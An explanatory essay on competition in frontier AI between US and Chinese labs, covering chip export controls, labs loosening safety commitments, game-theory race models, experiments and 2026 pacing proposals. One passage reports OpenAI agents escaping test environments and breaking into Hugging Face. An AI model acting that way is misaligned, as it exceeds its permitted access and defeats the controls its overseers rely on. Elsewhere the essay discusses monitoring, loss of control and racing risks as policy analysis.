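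The reaction to Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released on 16 July 2026, shows how quickly people can misjudge a rival. The model beat the best American models in a test of designing web pages and other user interfaces. The next day, Axios ran the headline *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). A week later, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found the model well behind the best American models at hacking. In a simulated attack with 32 steps, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, while the American models reached step 28.5. By late November, Ahmed was warning in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (2026) that the Chinese lag could grow to nine months.

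AI companies release new models quickly. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 and at least four successors by July 2026. Anthropic replaced its best public model at least three times between November 2025 and June 2026.

American companies also have far more money. According to The Next Web, private investment in AI was $285.9 billion in the United States and $12.4 billion in China, a ratio of 23 to 1. The comparison overstates the difference in total spending, because private investment leaves out Chinese government funding and what large companies spend from their own revenue.

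### DeepSeek's "Sputnik moment"

On 20 January 2025, DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model, which works through a problem in writing before it answers. R1 roughly matched OpenAI's o1 on several tests, and DeepSeek charged $2.19 for a million tokens (pieces of words) of output, compared with OpenAI's $60. A week later Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, lost nearly $600 billion in market value in one day.

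Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader in the Senate, said that people were calling R1 AI's "Sputnik moment". Liu and Widder (2026), in *The ‘AI Arms Race’ is Unhinged*, compare this reaction with that of Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency, which celebrated R1 for coming out of nowhere and putting China in the lead. In July 2026, Siskind (2026) applied the Sputnik comparison to Chinese AI again in *China's Sputnik moment*.

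R1, like Sputnik, was a weaker sign of foreign superiority than it seemed. OpenAI had already demonstrated a stronger model, o3, in December 2024. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, welcomed the new competitor and promised to bring some releases forward. The next release, o3-mini, came out on 31 January, but Altman had said before R1 appeared that it was a couple of weeks away, so R1 can't have brought it forward by much.

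Competition between American companies probably had a larger effect on timing in 2022. Google had developed a chatbot, LaMDA, but hadn't released it widely when OpenAI launched ChatGPT that November. Google announced a public chatbot, Bard, about ten weeks later. It had already done the underlying research, and rivalry brought the product forward. An early advertisement for Bard contained a factual error, and Google's parent company lost about $100 billion of its market value in a day.

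Prices are harder to interpret because they were falling anyway. In an interview with ChinaTalk, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that R1's low cost continued an existing trend, though he runs a competing company and had a reason to play down DeepSeek's achievement. He had estimated in January 2025 that better methods cut the cost of a given level of ability about fourfold each year. At that rate, a model that matches a nine-month-old one should cost about 35 per cent as much to build, even if no company is trying to undercut another. But R1's price was less than 4 per cent of o1's, and a large part of that difference probably reflected OpenAI's profit margin, which competition could reduce.

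By 2026, DeepSeek's price advantage over similar American models was much smaller. CAISI compared DeepSeek's V4 Pro with GPT-5.4 mini, an American model of about the same ability. V4 Pro was cheaper on five of seven tests, with costs ranging from 53 per cent lower to 41 per cent higher.

The clearest benefit of the Chinese challenge may be wider access to strong models. Since January 2026 the best open-weight models have been only about four months behind the best closed ones on Epoch AI's index, and several of the strongest open-weight models are Chinese. A university or small company can run and modify them without permission from an American lab. After R1, Altman conceded that OpenAI had been on the wrong side of history about openness, and in August 2025 the company released its first open-weight language models since 2019. Rivalry was not the only cause of wider access, since Meta was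 already giving away its models before R1.

Open release also spreads dangerous abilities, and nobody can recall a model once people have downloaded it. UK AISI and CAISI found that Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting cyberattacks in their tests. The Decoder quotes UK AISI's warning of "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse".

### Rivalry, money and computing power

AI might have advanced almost as fast without a Chinese rival, because American companies expect enormous profits. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) notes that Anthropic is preparing to sell shares to the public and sees a potential market of $30 trillion. Investors have good commercial reasons to fund AI, unlike the Moon landing, which Congress would not have funded for its commercial value.

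The dates also suggest that DeepSeek did not start the American building boom. On 3 January 2025, before DeepSeek released R1, Microsoft announced that it was spending about $80 billion that financial year on data centres for AI. OpenAI and its partners announced Stargate, a plan to invest up to $500 billion, the day after R1 came out, so they must have prepared it earlier. Competition among American companies and older fears of China could still have influenced both plans. Liu and Widder find that American officials responded to R1's efficiency by calling for even faster construction.

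Computing power is a separate advantage. In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, Parrack (2026) estimates that the United States has nine times as much computing power for AI as China. A leading American lab has about 3.5 times as much as a Chinese competitor, which might let it do research about 1.9 times as fast. The gain in speed is smaller than the advantage in computing power because researchers can't usefully run every experiment at once.

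Chinese models are only months behind American ones, even though American labs may be able to do research nearly twice as fast. Following is easier than leading, as Rome showed when it copied Carthage's ships. Chinese labs can read published research and see which approaches worked. They can also use distillation, which means training a model on another model's answers. The White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, has accused Moonshot of distilling one of Anthropic's models, according to The Decoder. Because copying lets a follower stay close, a narrow gap is poor evidence that the follower could have led.

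Rivalry has also made leading labs more secretive. According to Fudan University's summary of the AI Index, developers released 80 of the 95 notable models of 2025 without their training code. Only four were fully open-source. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose the size of their models or training datasets. Each lab therefore probably pays to repeat some experiments that another has already done. Chinese labs have partly offset this by publishing models and methods that American labs can also use.

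### Did chip controls slow China or spur it?

The United States began restricting exports of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022. Nvidia responded by designing the H800, a lower-performance chip that it could still legally sell there, and DeepSeek trained R1 on these chips. The United States extended the restrictions to the H800 in October 2023.

American and Chinese officials drew opposite lessons from R1. Liu and Widder describe a congressional committee's report that treated R1 as evidence of gaps in the export controls and accused Nvidia of skirting them. Xinhua argued that R1 had disproved the belief that controls could hold China back, and that sanctions only force Chinese companies to innovate.

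Export controls could make Chinese engineers more inventive and still leave China further behind. Suppose a lab would have had 100 units of computing power without controls but gets only 50. If the shortage pushes its engineers to get 50 per cent more out of every chip, the lab can do 75 units' worth of work, a quarter less than it could have done without controls. It would have to double its efficiency to make up the whole loss. If it publishes its methods, American labs can apply them to far more chips.

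DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that the company's problem had never been money but the ban on advanced chips. This is good evidence that the ban hurt, since Liang had no obvious reason to make American policy look effective. According to Liu and Widder, Chinese engineers discussing R1 online also pointed out that DeepSeek still depended on Nvidia's software.

Anthropic has been one of the strongest supporters of the controls. Its representative told the Senate that access to advanced chips and chipmaking tools was the most significant controllable factor that could let China close the gap (Chhabra, 2025). Anthropic would benefit commercially if Chinese competitors were weaker, just as Nvidia would benefit from selling them more chips.

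The number of months by which Chinese labs trail American ones can't show whether chip export controls slowed them, because nobody knows how large the gap would have been without controls. Controls may also work slowly, since labs can use old chips for years, and their effect may change later if they help Chinese chipmakers win customers from Nvidia. The evidence so far suggests that controls slowed Chinese labs overall while making them more efficient, but it isn't enough to estimate the delay reliably.

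### What competition has done to safety

Companies publish many of their safety commitments, so we can see how competition has changed them. In April 2025 OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework, which sets out the safeguards required for dangerous models. OpenAI said it "may adjust our requirements" if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promised to confirm first that the risks had really changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and check that it would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. Fortune (2025) reports that this clause drew criticism. The conditions are fairly strict, but OpenAI would decide for itself whether it had met them.

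Anthropic made a larger change. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that in 2023 the company promised to pause development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models became more dangerous. Anthropic dropped that promise in February 2026. An executive told *Time*, in remarks quoted by Semafor, that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

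Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) argues that if one lab paused while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the lab that paused would lose its ability to do safety research on the best models. Anthropic now separates what it will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It says it cannot commit to the industry-wide measures on its own, but it has promised to follow them when it can be confident that other relevant developers are doing so.

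This reasoning is plausible, but it leaves out the possibility that a careful lab near the front makes the others hurry. In the race models described earlier, competitors work hardest when they are close together. Anthropic's policy can't show whether the company does more good by influencing the race or more harm by intensifying it. Anthropic also acknowledges that the situation it describes had not yet arisen, so it gave up the promise in anticipation of pressure from rivals.

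OpenAI has also greatly shortened its safety reviews since GPT-4, according to reports mentioned by The Decoder. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that some testers had only days to examine new models, whereas GPT-4's testers had months. OpenAI had automated more of its tests, which could explain part of the change. But some of GPT-4's dangers were found only after months of testing, so shorter reviews probably miss some problems.

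Haste can also slow a company down. In 2026 OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, escaped from test environments and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Parrack estimates that failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release delayed at least one frontier lab, OpenAI, by weeks to months. No public investigation has shown that rivalry caused these failures. OpenAI tightened its rules only after something had gone wrong, as NASA did after the Apollo 1 fire. In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* said that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing the most concerning training runs.

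Safety measures take resources that could go to research. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reports that OpenAI's new monitoring adds about 20 per cent to its computing costs. If that left less for research, Parrack's estimates imply that research would slow by roughly a tenth, or a little over a month a year. That delay is small compared with America's average lead over China, but it could be enough for a lab to lose its lead over another American lab. The domestic race may therefore put more pressure on safety than the race with China.

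Competition has sometimes improved safety practice. Anthropic first published its safety policy in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind published theirs within eight months. Governments were also asking for such policies, so imitation was not the only reason. In August 2025 Anthropic and OpenAI published tests of each other's models, which is useful because a rival has little reason to overlook faults. Disclosure also improved slightly after the release of R1, which showed users its full written reasoning. About two weeks after that release, OpenAI began showing more of o3-mini's reasoning.

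Amodei calls this kind of competition a "race to the top". In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), he commits Anthropic to giving outside evaluators the same sort of access employees have, whatever other companies do. He also accepts that commercial incentives can produce a race to the bottom. Karpf replies that a company winning the commercial race shouldn't be trusted to police it.

In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts to rate 24 risks. Competitive dynamics tied for the most severe, with the experts giving it a 16.6 per cent chance of causing catastrophic harm within five years if current practices continue. "Catastrophic" could mean a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, which is a much lower bar. With practical safety measures in place, the experts gave five risks more than a 10 per cent chance of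 catastrophe, and competition was not one of them. These estimates are opinions, but they suggest that the harm from competition depends a great deal on the rules.

### The case for racing

The American government made its case for racing in America's AI Action Plan of July 2025, which says that whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set global standards and gain broad economic and military benefits. The plan proposes removing regulations and building data centres and power supplies faster. It also supports open-weight models and some safety research on understanding and controlling AI.

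In 2024 an advisory commission to Congress recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most mental work at least as well as people. President Donald Trump said in 2026, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, also supports measures that speed up American innovation and slow down rivals.

Some people who take the dangers of AI seriously support the security argument. In a passage quoted in Bauschard's *The Race to What?* (2026), Amodei says that Chinese projects would run the safety risks that American companies are trying to prevent. He adds that if the projects avoided those risks, China could dominate democracies militarily, for example with AI-controlled drones. In an essay on AI leadership in 2028, Anthropic argues that democracies must lead because the leading countries can shape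 the rules for AI.

A related argument is that stopping would achieve little because the rival would continue. In *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, Leavy (2026) applies this argument even to a slowdown. The Associated Press (2026) notes in *As the world debates the risks of AI* that both countries have kept racing while expressing concern about the dangers.

The benefits of AI could also be very large. Amodei believes it could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and mentions that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. About 60 million people die each year. If AI eventually prevented a tenth of those deaths, bringing it forward by a year would save 6 million lives. But if the extra speed also raised the chance of human extinction by more than about 0.07 percentage points, the expected deaths among people alive today would outnumber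 the lives saved. The potential to save lives is an argument for speed, but it supports rivalry only if rivalry brings the cures sooner.

Chinese official statements set competitive goals but also call for cooperation. The government's 2017 plan aimed to make China the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. In July 2025, three days after the American plan came out, Premier Li Qiang proposed a global organisation for cooperation on AI and warned that the technology could become limited to a few countries and companies. The "AI Plus" policy, issued the following month, focused on spreading AI through the economy and set a target of more than 90 per cent use of AI devices and agents by 2030.

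### The case against racing

Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) argue in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that a race exposes the United States to three dangers. It might lose. The race might lead to war, because states could fear that a rival was about to gain a decisive advantage. Or humans might lose control of superintelligence, AI far more capable than they are, in which case the country that built it first would gain nothing by winning. Rendall and colleagues add that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence, so American efforts to win could provoke the competition they are meant to prepare for.

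The United States hurried to build the atomic bomb before Germany, which was barely trying, and it could make a similar mistake with China over AI. The parallel is imperfect because China has capable labs and a stated aim of leading. But leading in factories and consumer products is a different goal from building superintelligence first, and a government that confuses the two could take needless risks.

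Bauschard asks what a lead would consist of. One country could have the best model while another has more robots, factories and energy, and a small advantage on a test doesn't amount to military dominance. He also thinks Amodei contradicts himself by describing powerful AI as hard to control when discussing safety but as an obedient weapon when discussing China. Amodei could answer that both are possible and that he has to plan for each. Even so, the more likely it is that nobody can control the technology, the less there is to gain from getting it first.

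A large lead could also be dangerous. Bauschard cites a warning that Chinese leaders might act against Taiwan or disrupt American AI work if they thought American companies were close to AGI. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* criticises the belief that the first country to build something like AGI wins everything, and argues that the race will have many losers and no winners.

Opponents of racing don't agree on what to do instead. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, wants the United States to pause and seek an agreement with China, but to resume as slowly as possible if China insists on racing. He therefore accepts part of the security argument. He disagrees with Amodei mainly about time, since he thinks making superintelligence safe could take many years, while the American lead is only months.

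### Whether "race" is the right word

A race needs a goal whose reward depends on reaching it first, and people disagree about what the goal in AI is. Senator Mark Kelly argues in *The AI Race America Needs to Win* (Kelly, 2026) that the finish line has to be economic opportunity for all Americans. A country could reach that goal second and lose very little. Chip companies, hospitals and schools can likewise benefit from AI whichever country has the top-ranked model.

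Ordinary competition among the labs is closer to a lasting rivalry than a race, because customers can switch when a better model comes out and a lead may last only a few months. Much of the contest between the two governments resembles a prestige race, since a new Chinese model attracts attention even when it scores lower on tests.

Rivalry among AI companies and states would become a true race if the first AI to reach some level of ability could improve itself so quickly that nobody else could catch up. Amodei says that AI's growing ability to build its successors has sped up progress drastically since the summer of 2026. That makes an early lead more valuable, but the lead might not be permanent, because a follower could still copy the results or steal the model.

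Liu and Widder argue that talk of a race helps to create one. Officials use it to justify spending and restrictions, then cite the resulting data centres and chip controls as evidence that the race is real. Their study compares what people in the two countries said about DeepSeek, so it can't show how much spending the talk led to. But if leaders in both countries believe that the first to build superintelligence will dominate the other, they have a reason to hurry even if they are wrong.

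## Racing toward AI when the danger is shared

Haste in the space race mainly endangered the crews, and neither the Apollo 1 fire nor the Soyuz 1 crash harmed the rival country. An AI system that escaped human control could harm everyone, including developers who had been careful. A lab that speeds up would keep the gains from being early, while its rivals and the public would bear most of the added danger.

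Suppose three labs each expect future profits worth 600, and a catastrophe would wipe out all of them. One lab can skip some testing, which would take 10 in profits from the other two but raise the chance of catastrophe by 1 percentage point. The extra danger costs that lab 6 on average, so it comes out 4 ahead. It also costs the other two labs 6 each, on top of the profits they lose to the first. Each lab therefore does better by skipping the tests, whatever the others do, but if all three skip them, none takes profits from the others and each is 18 worse off.

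### Cutting safety to finish first

Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman published the first well-known model of this problem, *Racing to the Precipice*, in 2016. Each team in the model has a level of ability and chooses how careful to be, on a scale from 0 to 1. Care slows a team down, so its score is its ability minus its care, and the highest score wins. The chance that the winner's AI is safe equals the winner's care, and if the AI isn't safe, everyone loses everything.

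The result depends on how much the teams dislike losing to each other, which the model calls enmity. At an enmity of 1, a rival's safe AI is worth nothing to a team. At 0, it is worth as much as the team's own. When everybody knows everybody's ability, the leader chooses:

Leader's care = lead over the next team ÷ enmity (up to a maximum of 1)

If the lead is 0.3 and the enmity is 0.5, the leader's care is 0.6. The second team could win by lowering its own care to just under 0.3, which would give it a 30 per cent chance of a safe AI worth 1. If it lets the leader win, it gets a 60 per cent chance of a safe AI worth 0.5. These options are equally good, so the leader can't be any more careful without tempting the second team to overtake it. The chance of disaster is 40 per cent, and it rises to 70 per cent at an enmity of 1.

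Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman also found that the danger can rise when there are more teams or when teams know more about each other's abilities. Their model doesn't include time, so it can't show how much a race speeds up development or how long a safer approach would take.

### Three labs and a common rule

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) extends the analysis over time, from when AI can automate machine-learning engineering to when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab divides its computing power, or compute, among serving customers, research that makes its models more capable, and safety research. Compute doubles every six months and better models also speed up research, so at full speed a lab needs about 15 months to get halfway and only 3 more to finish.

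The danger is a monthly hazard, meaning the chance that a catastrophe happens in a given month if none has happened yet. A hazard of 1 per cent a month adds up to a probability of about 11 per cent over a year. Part of the hazard comes from using a powerful model, and part from training a stronger one whose properties nobody knows yet. Safety research reduces both parts, and a year of it at the normal rate cuts the hazard at every later stage to about 36 per cent of what it would have been.

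Labs that slow down know more about safety when they reach each stage, but they also spend longer exposed to the danger at that stage. If they learned nothing from safety research, going slower would only make a catastrophe more likely.

Gan works out how much safer one more month of delay must make the world before a lab will accept it. A common rule that sets the same research spending for every lab, and maximises their combined value, requires only that the month cut total hazard by more than the monthly discount rate. A racing lab requires much more:

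Required cut in hazard = N × r + κ × (N − 1) × π

N is the number of labs, r is the discount rate of 0.25 per cent a month, κ measures how much a month's head start improves a lab's odds of winning the commercial prize, and π is the prize's share of the industry's final value. In the main example there are three labs, κ is 7.5 per cent and π is one half. The first term is 0.75 per cent, three times the discount rate, because each lab counts only a third of the hazard that its own speed adds. The second term is 7.5 per cent and reflects the chance of taking the prize from the other two labs. The two terms sum to about 8.3 per cent a month, 33 times what the common rule requires.

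| Situation | Compute spent on capability research | Months to finish | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three labs racing | 50% | 18 | 75% |
| Three labs, no reward for being early | 0.33% | 55 | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 | 6% |
| Common rule, at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 | 47% |
| Two labs racing | 11% | 28 | 53% |
| Four or five labs racing | 95% | 15 | 81% |

These figures describe a scenario, not a forecast. The 18 months and the 75 per cent are inputs that Gan took from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan also assumed that racing labs spend half their compute on capability research, and set κ to produce that result. The model therefore calculates how much difference a common rule would make if the inputs were right. It can't be used to estimate how dangerous AI is or how hard the labs are racing.

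If we assume that racing carries a smaller chance of catastrophe, 25 per cent, the common rule cuts it to 3.8 per cent, a reduction of 21 percentage points instead of 69. The commercial prize then accounts for 44 per cent of the difference instead of 65, averaged over two ways of doing the calculation. The rest comes from the labs ignoring most of the hazard they create.

If the risk is below about 12 per cent, the model's assumptions fail, because labs would use more than half their compute for capability research even without a prize for being early. Gan cites surveys in which the median AI researcher puts the risk at 5 to 10 per cent. Those estimates are low enough to make the main example look like an extreme case, though they aren't for an unrestrained race, which ought to be more dangerous.

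The common rule is extreme too. Research almost stops, and it finishes only because compute keeps growing, to nearly 2,900 times its original level after 69 months. The rule also maximises only the value of the labs. It leaves out what patients and customers would lose by waiting more than four extra years, and what everyone outside the labs would lose in a catastrophe.

One lab can achieve some of this alone. If it cuts its research to the level of the common rule, the other two slow from 50 to 35 per cent, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 57 per cent. That reduction is only 27 per cent of what the rule would achieve if it bound all three labs, which supports Anthropic's argument that a lone pause does little, but 18 percentage points is still a large reduction. However, when the prize is small compared with what each lab keeps anyway, a slight slowdown by one lab makes the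 others speed up.

### Why sharing everything could slow the race

In Gan's model, labs would also slow to the pace of the common rule if each published its capability findings immediately. No lab could get ahead, so speed would earn no prize. Each lab's research would also move the whole industry forward, and the lab would face all the danger that its research added. If one lab's extra work brought the technology a month closer for all three, that lab would weigh one month's benefit to itself against one month's worth of added danger, as a planner would.

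This reverses the usual effect of openness. In the earlier example, where two laboratories each needed 12 results, sharing halved the time. Gan's formula leaves out that gain. It assumes the shared technology advances according to the labs' average effort, so three labs that pool their work go no faster than one. Real labs that stopped repeating each other's experiments would probably get more done with the same compute. This would offset some of the slowdown, and perhaps all of it if the labs had never been racing very hard.

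Gan lists other ways real publication falls short. A lab that publishes late keeps a head start until then, and a lab that holds back some research has a private reason to hurry. Foreign rivals can read the findings too. Sharing can still be useful, but releasing an open-weight model months after training it is very different from the sharing described in the theoretical model.

### Restraint without a rule

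Gan's labs choose one speed and keep to it, whereas real labs can watch each other and react. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study two firms that can change speed at any moment, from a stop to full speed. Safety research advances at a constant rate, slower than the firms' top speed. There is no danger while the more advanced firm stays within what safety research can handle. Beyond that limit, the firms risk a disaster that would permanently end both firms' profits, and the risk can grow as the leader gets further ahead of safety research.

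Suppose a year of racing raises a firm's profits by roughly 30 per cent and lowers its rival's by roughly 20 per cent, and safety research moves at half the speed of a racing firm. If both race, each firm's profits grow by about 10 per cent a year. If both keep to the speed of safety research, profits grow by about 5 per cent. Both firms are then better off racing together as long as it carries a hazard of less than about 5 per cent a year.

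When the danger is that low, the firms cannot sustain restraint. Either would do better by breaking away, even if the other followed.

When the danger is moderate, rival firms may race or hold back, depending on what each expects the other to do. A firm that is level with its rival and expects it to race regardless has no reason to pause. If it paused, it would lose business without making anyone safer, because the danger depends on whichever firm is further ahead. But if each expects the other to stop when it stops and race when it races, both can hold back without any outside authority.

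When the danger is high enough, unlimited racing is no longer stable, because the leading firm would rather stop and wait for safety research, or for its rival, than continue.

"Low" here means low for the firms. The two firms in the example would keep racing at a constant hazard of 3 per cent a year, which adds up to a 45 per cent chance of disaster over twenty years. Fudenberg and Koh count only lost profits as the cost of a disaster, and note that restraint would be easier if firms also cared about the harm to society. The difference between the firms' losses and society's is the strongest reason for governments to get involved, because the firms might accept a race that the public never would.

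In this model, faster safety research and greater patience both make restraint easier, but neither guarantees it. In the version where hazard rises in proportion to distance, the firms may race even when safety research moves almost as fast as they do.

The two models differ on whether voluntary promises to go slower would hold. In Gan's, they would fail because each lab would gain by breaking its promise. In Fudenberg and Koh's, they can hold at middling levels of danger because a firm that breaks its promise sets off a race it doesn't want. This only works if firms can see what their rivals are doing. If new capabilities stay hidden until a firm releases them, it can build a lead before its rivals respond, and the longer that delay, the more tempting it is to cheat.

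That seems to contradict Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, who found that information could make a race more dangerous. But the teams in their model choose how careful to be only once, so when they learn that a rival is close, they can use that only to decide how much safety to give up. Firms that can keep adjusting their speed can also use the information to enforce restraint.

### People and language models in a simulated race

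Nobody has tested these theories on real labs, but researchers have watched people play simplified versions of the race. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), pairs of participants chose repeatedly between "Safe" and "Unsafe" development. Safe moved a player forward one step and Unsafe one and a half. Unsafe also paid more in every round. After the first five rounds, each further round had a 20 per cent chance of being the last.

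The player in front at the end won a prize of 100, but might then suffer a setback and lose everything. The chance of a setback was the share of the player's choices that were Unsafe, multiplied by 10, 60 or 90 per cent, depending on the group. In the 60 per cent group, a winner who had chosen Unsafe half the time had a 30 per cent chance of losing everything.

Before collecting the data, Fernández Domingos and Han predicted that a higher maximum risk would make people more careful, but they found no difference between the 60 and 90 per cent groups. They also expected people's general willingness to take risks to predict their choices, and it didn't.

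They then looked for other patterns in 2,888 decisions by 338 people, and the clearest was that players responded to their opponent's last move. Among players who were level with their opponent and had just chosen Safe, the odds of switching to Unsafe were almost twice as high if the opponent had just played Unsafe. Restraint in Fudenberg and Koh's model relies on this kind of tit-for-tat behaviour, although it can also keep a race going once somebody starts one.

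The evidence for the claim in the paper's title is weaker. Players who had fallen behind chose Unsafe more often when both sides had just played Safe, but the result was barely significant in one of the two fullest statistical models and not significant in the other. Among players who had just chosen Unsafe themselves, the estimates point slightly the other way. All of these patterns came from searching the data after the planned tests had failed, so they need to be confirmed in a new experiment.

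The danger in this game also fell only on the player who took the risk. The experiment therefore tests how people behave under competitive pressure, but it provides little evidence about whether they would be more or less careful if a mistake could ruin their opponent too.

Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, had language models play the same game and a version for three to five players. They first checked whether the models understood the game. The models could often state the rules well but still lose track of who was ahead or miscalculate the payoffs. Relabelling the answers or doing the arithmetic for the models could change their later choices, even though the game was the same.

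The seven systems tested had no common strategy. Two systems could play Unsafe equally often overall but respond quite differently to an opponent or to falling behind. Adding players had no consistent effect, whereas Gan's model predicts that labs race harder when there are more of them. These results are weak evidence against Gan's model, because a language model that can't keep track of the score is a poor stand-in for a company. They are a stronger reason not to use language models to predict how companies or governments would behave.

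### The White House accord

President Trump and the heads of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. The companies were the AI developers OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI, and the chipmaker Nvidia. The accord uses "super intelligence" to mean AI because Trump prefers that name, according to Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) in *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*.

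The accord, quoted in Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026), calls for four layers of control at each company. Companies must monitor their models for dangerous abilities during training and use, and make sure the models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways". An internal team must check that the controls work, an independent outside auditor must check them again, and an independent committee of the board must oversee the results.

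The one-page document has no penalties. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing". Amodei signed but told reporters it was only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks said the companies were accepting responsibility for safety. The text leaves open the possibility of turning the four layers into law.

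Neither the accord nor a law based on it would limit how fast the companies go. Gan argues that the accord therefore won't slow the race, since each lab would gain as much from speed as before. It could still make the race safer if it got labs to do more safety work. If every lab in the model raises safety research from 5 to 25 per cent of its compute, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 54 per cent. Part of the benefit is lost because labs respond by racing faster, raising capability research from 50 to 75 per cent of their compute. With the same amount of safety research and a common rule on speed, the chance would fall to 4.1 per cent.

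The one-page accord calls for audits, not the fivefold increase in safety spending behind the fall of 21 percentage points, and Gan's model can't be used to predict how well audits will work. Companies also don't have to publish the results. An auditor may learn what a lab is hiding, but the lab's rivals won't, so the accord does little to create the openness that Fudenberg and Koh consider important for restraint.

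### Talks between the United States and China

No Chinese company signed the accord, but Trump and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, agreed at a summit in September 2026 to open a channel on AI safety, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that the White House called it the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and said it would meet by November.

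The leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) says they agreed to establish minimum guardrails for AI safety and discussed superintelligence without defining it. The next day the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said they had also agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

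Udinmwen (2026) notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how the military promise would work. It would be hard to check, because an officer who spends only a few seconds approving each target an AI suggests is still "involved" in the decision. The promise also covers how armies use AI, not how quickly anyone develops it.

The rivalry continued alongside the talks. According to BigGo Finance, the United States tightened its limits on exports of advanced AI chips to China just before the Shenzhen meeting. The superpowers also built weapons while they negotiated during the Cold War, but their 1972 agreement set numerical limits, and the Shenzhen agreements contain nothing comparable.

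Fudenberg and Koh's model is about companies, but they think it might also apply to the two countries. If it does, and the danger is in the middle range, talks could help even without a treaty by convincing each government that if it slowed down, the other would too. Talks would achieve much less if either government thought the danger was low.

### Proposals to pace the frontier

Pacing means slowing AI development so that safety work can keep up. Amodei called for it in September 2026 in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, soon voiced support. Fudenberg and Koh add that more than 1,300 computer scientists signed an open letter asking the US government to back an international effort to develop the tools needed for pacing.

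Amodei set out a more detailed plan in November, in the second part of the essay. It would require frontier labs to assess their risks, accept outside testing and let evaluators work inside the company. It would let the government block risky training. Labs would have to wait, perhaps for 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause.

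This wait is short compared with the delays in Gan's model, but even short delays lower the risk somewhat in that model. If all three racing labs halved their research, they would take about 22 months instead of 18, and the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75 to 66 per cent. Amodei's rule might produce a similar total delay if it applied to two successive models. The comparison is rough, because Gan's labs slow down throughout, while Amodei's would stop and start. It also assumes that labs would use the time to learn about safety.

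According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026), Altman and his OpenAI colleague Greg Brockman proposed at the end of November that labs agree on how far AI may exceed human ability, and raise the limit only when developers can show that they have adequate safeguards. This limit would restrain the race more directly than the accord does, because a lab that reached it couldn't get further ahead by working faster.

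The difficulty is measuring ability. OpenAI suggests using perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Jared Kaplan of Anthropic objects in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. Using it would also push labs toward reinforcement learning, or training by trial and error, which can make a model better at tasks without improving its text prediction. AI has no single test like the sea voyages that settled the longitude prize, and a lab under a badly chosen limit would race at whatever the limit didn't cover.

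### Objections to pacing

Many critics suspect the companies' motives. Fudenberg and Koh mention warnings that government intervention could mainly protect established firms and their profits. Sacks called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", meaning companies' use of regulation for their own benefit.

The models partly support this objection. Gan's common rule keeps the labs in the same relative positions, which suits the leaders best. Gan also finds less risk with two racing labs than with three, a result that an established lab could cite against newcomers. And an agreement among competitors to do less research looks a lot like a cartel. Gan answers that authorities could allow agreements on safety standards and the pace of research while still forbidding agreements on prices or output. Government rules that applied only to the most advanced labs would also place few burdens on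 small companies. A rule that benefits Anthropic or OpenAI could also make people safer, so the rule's details matter more than who proposed it.

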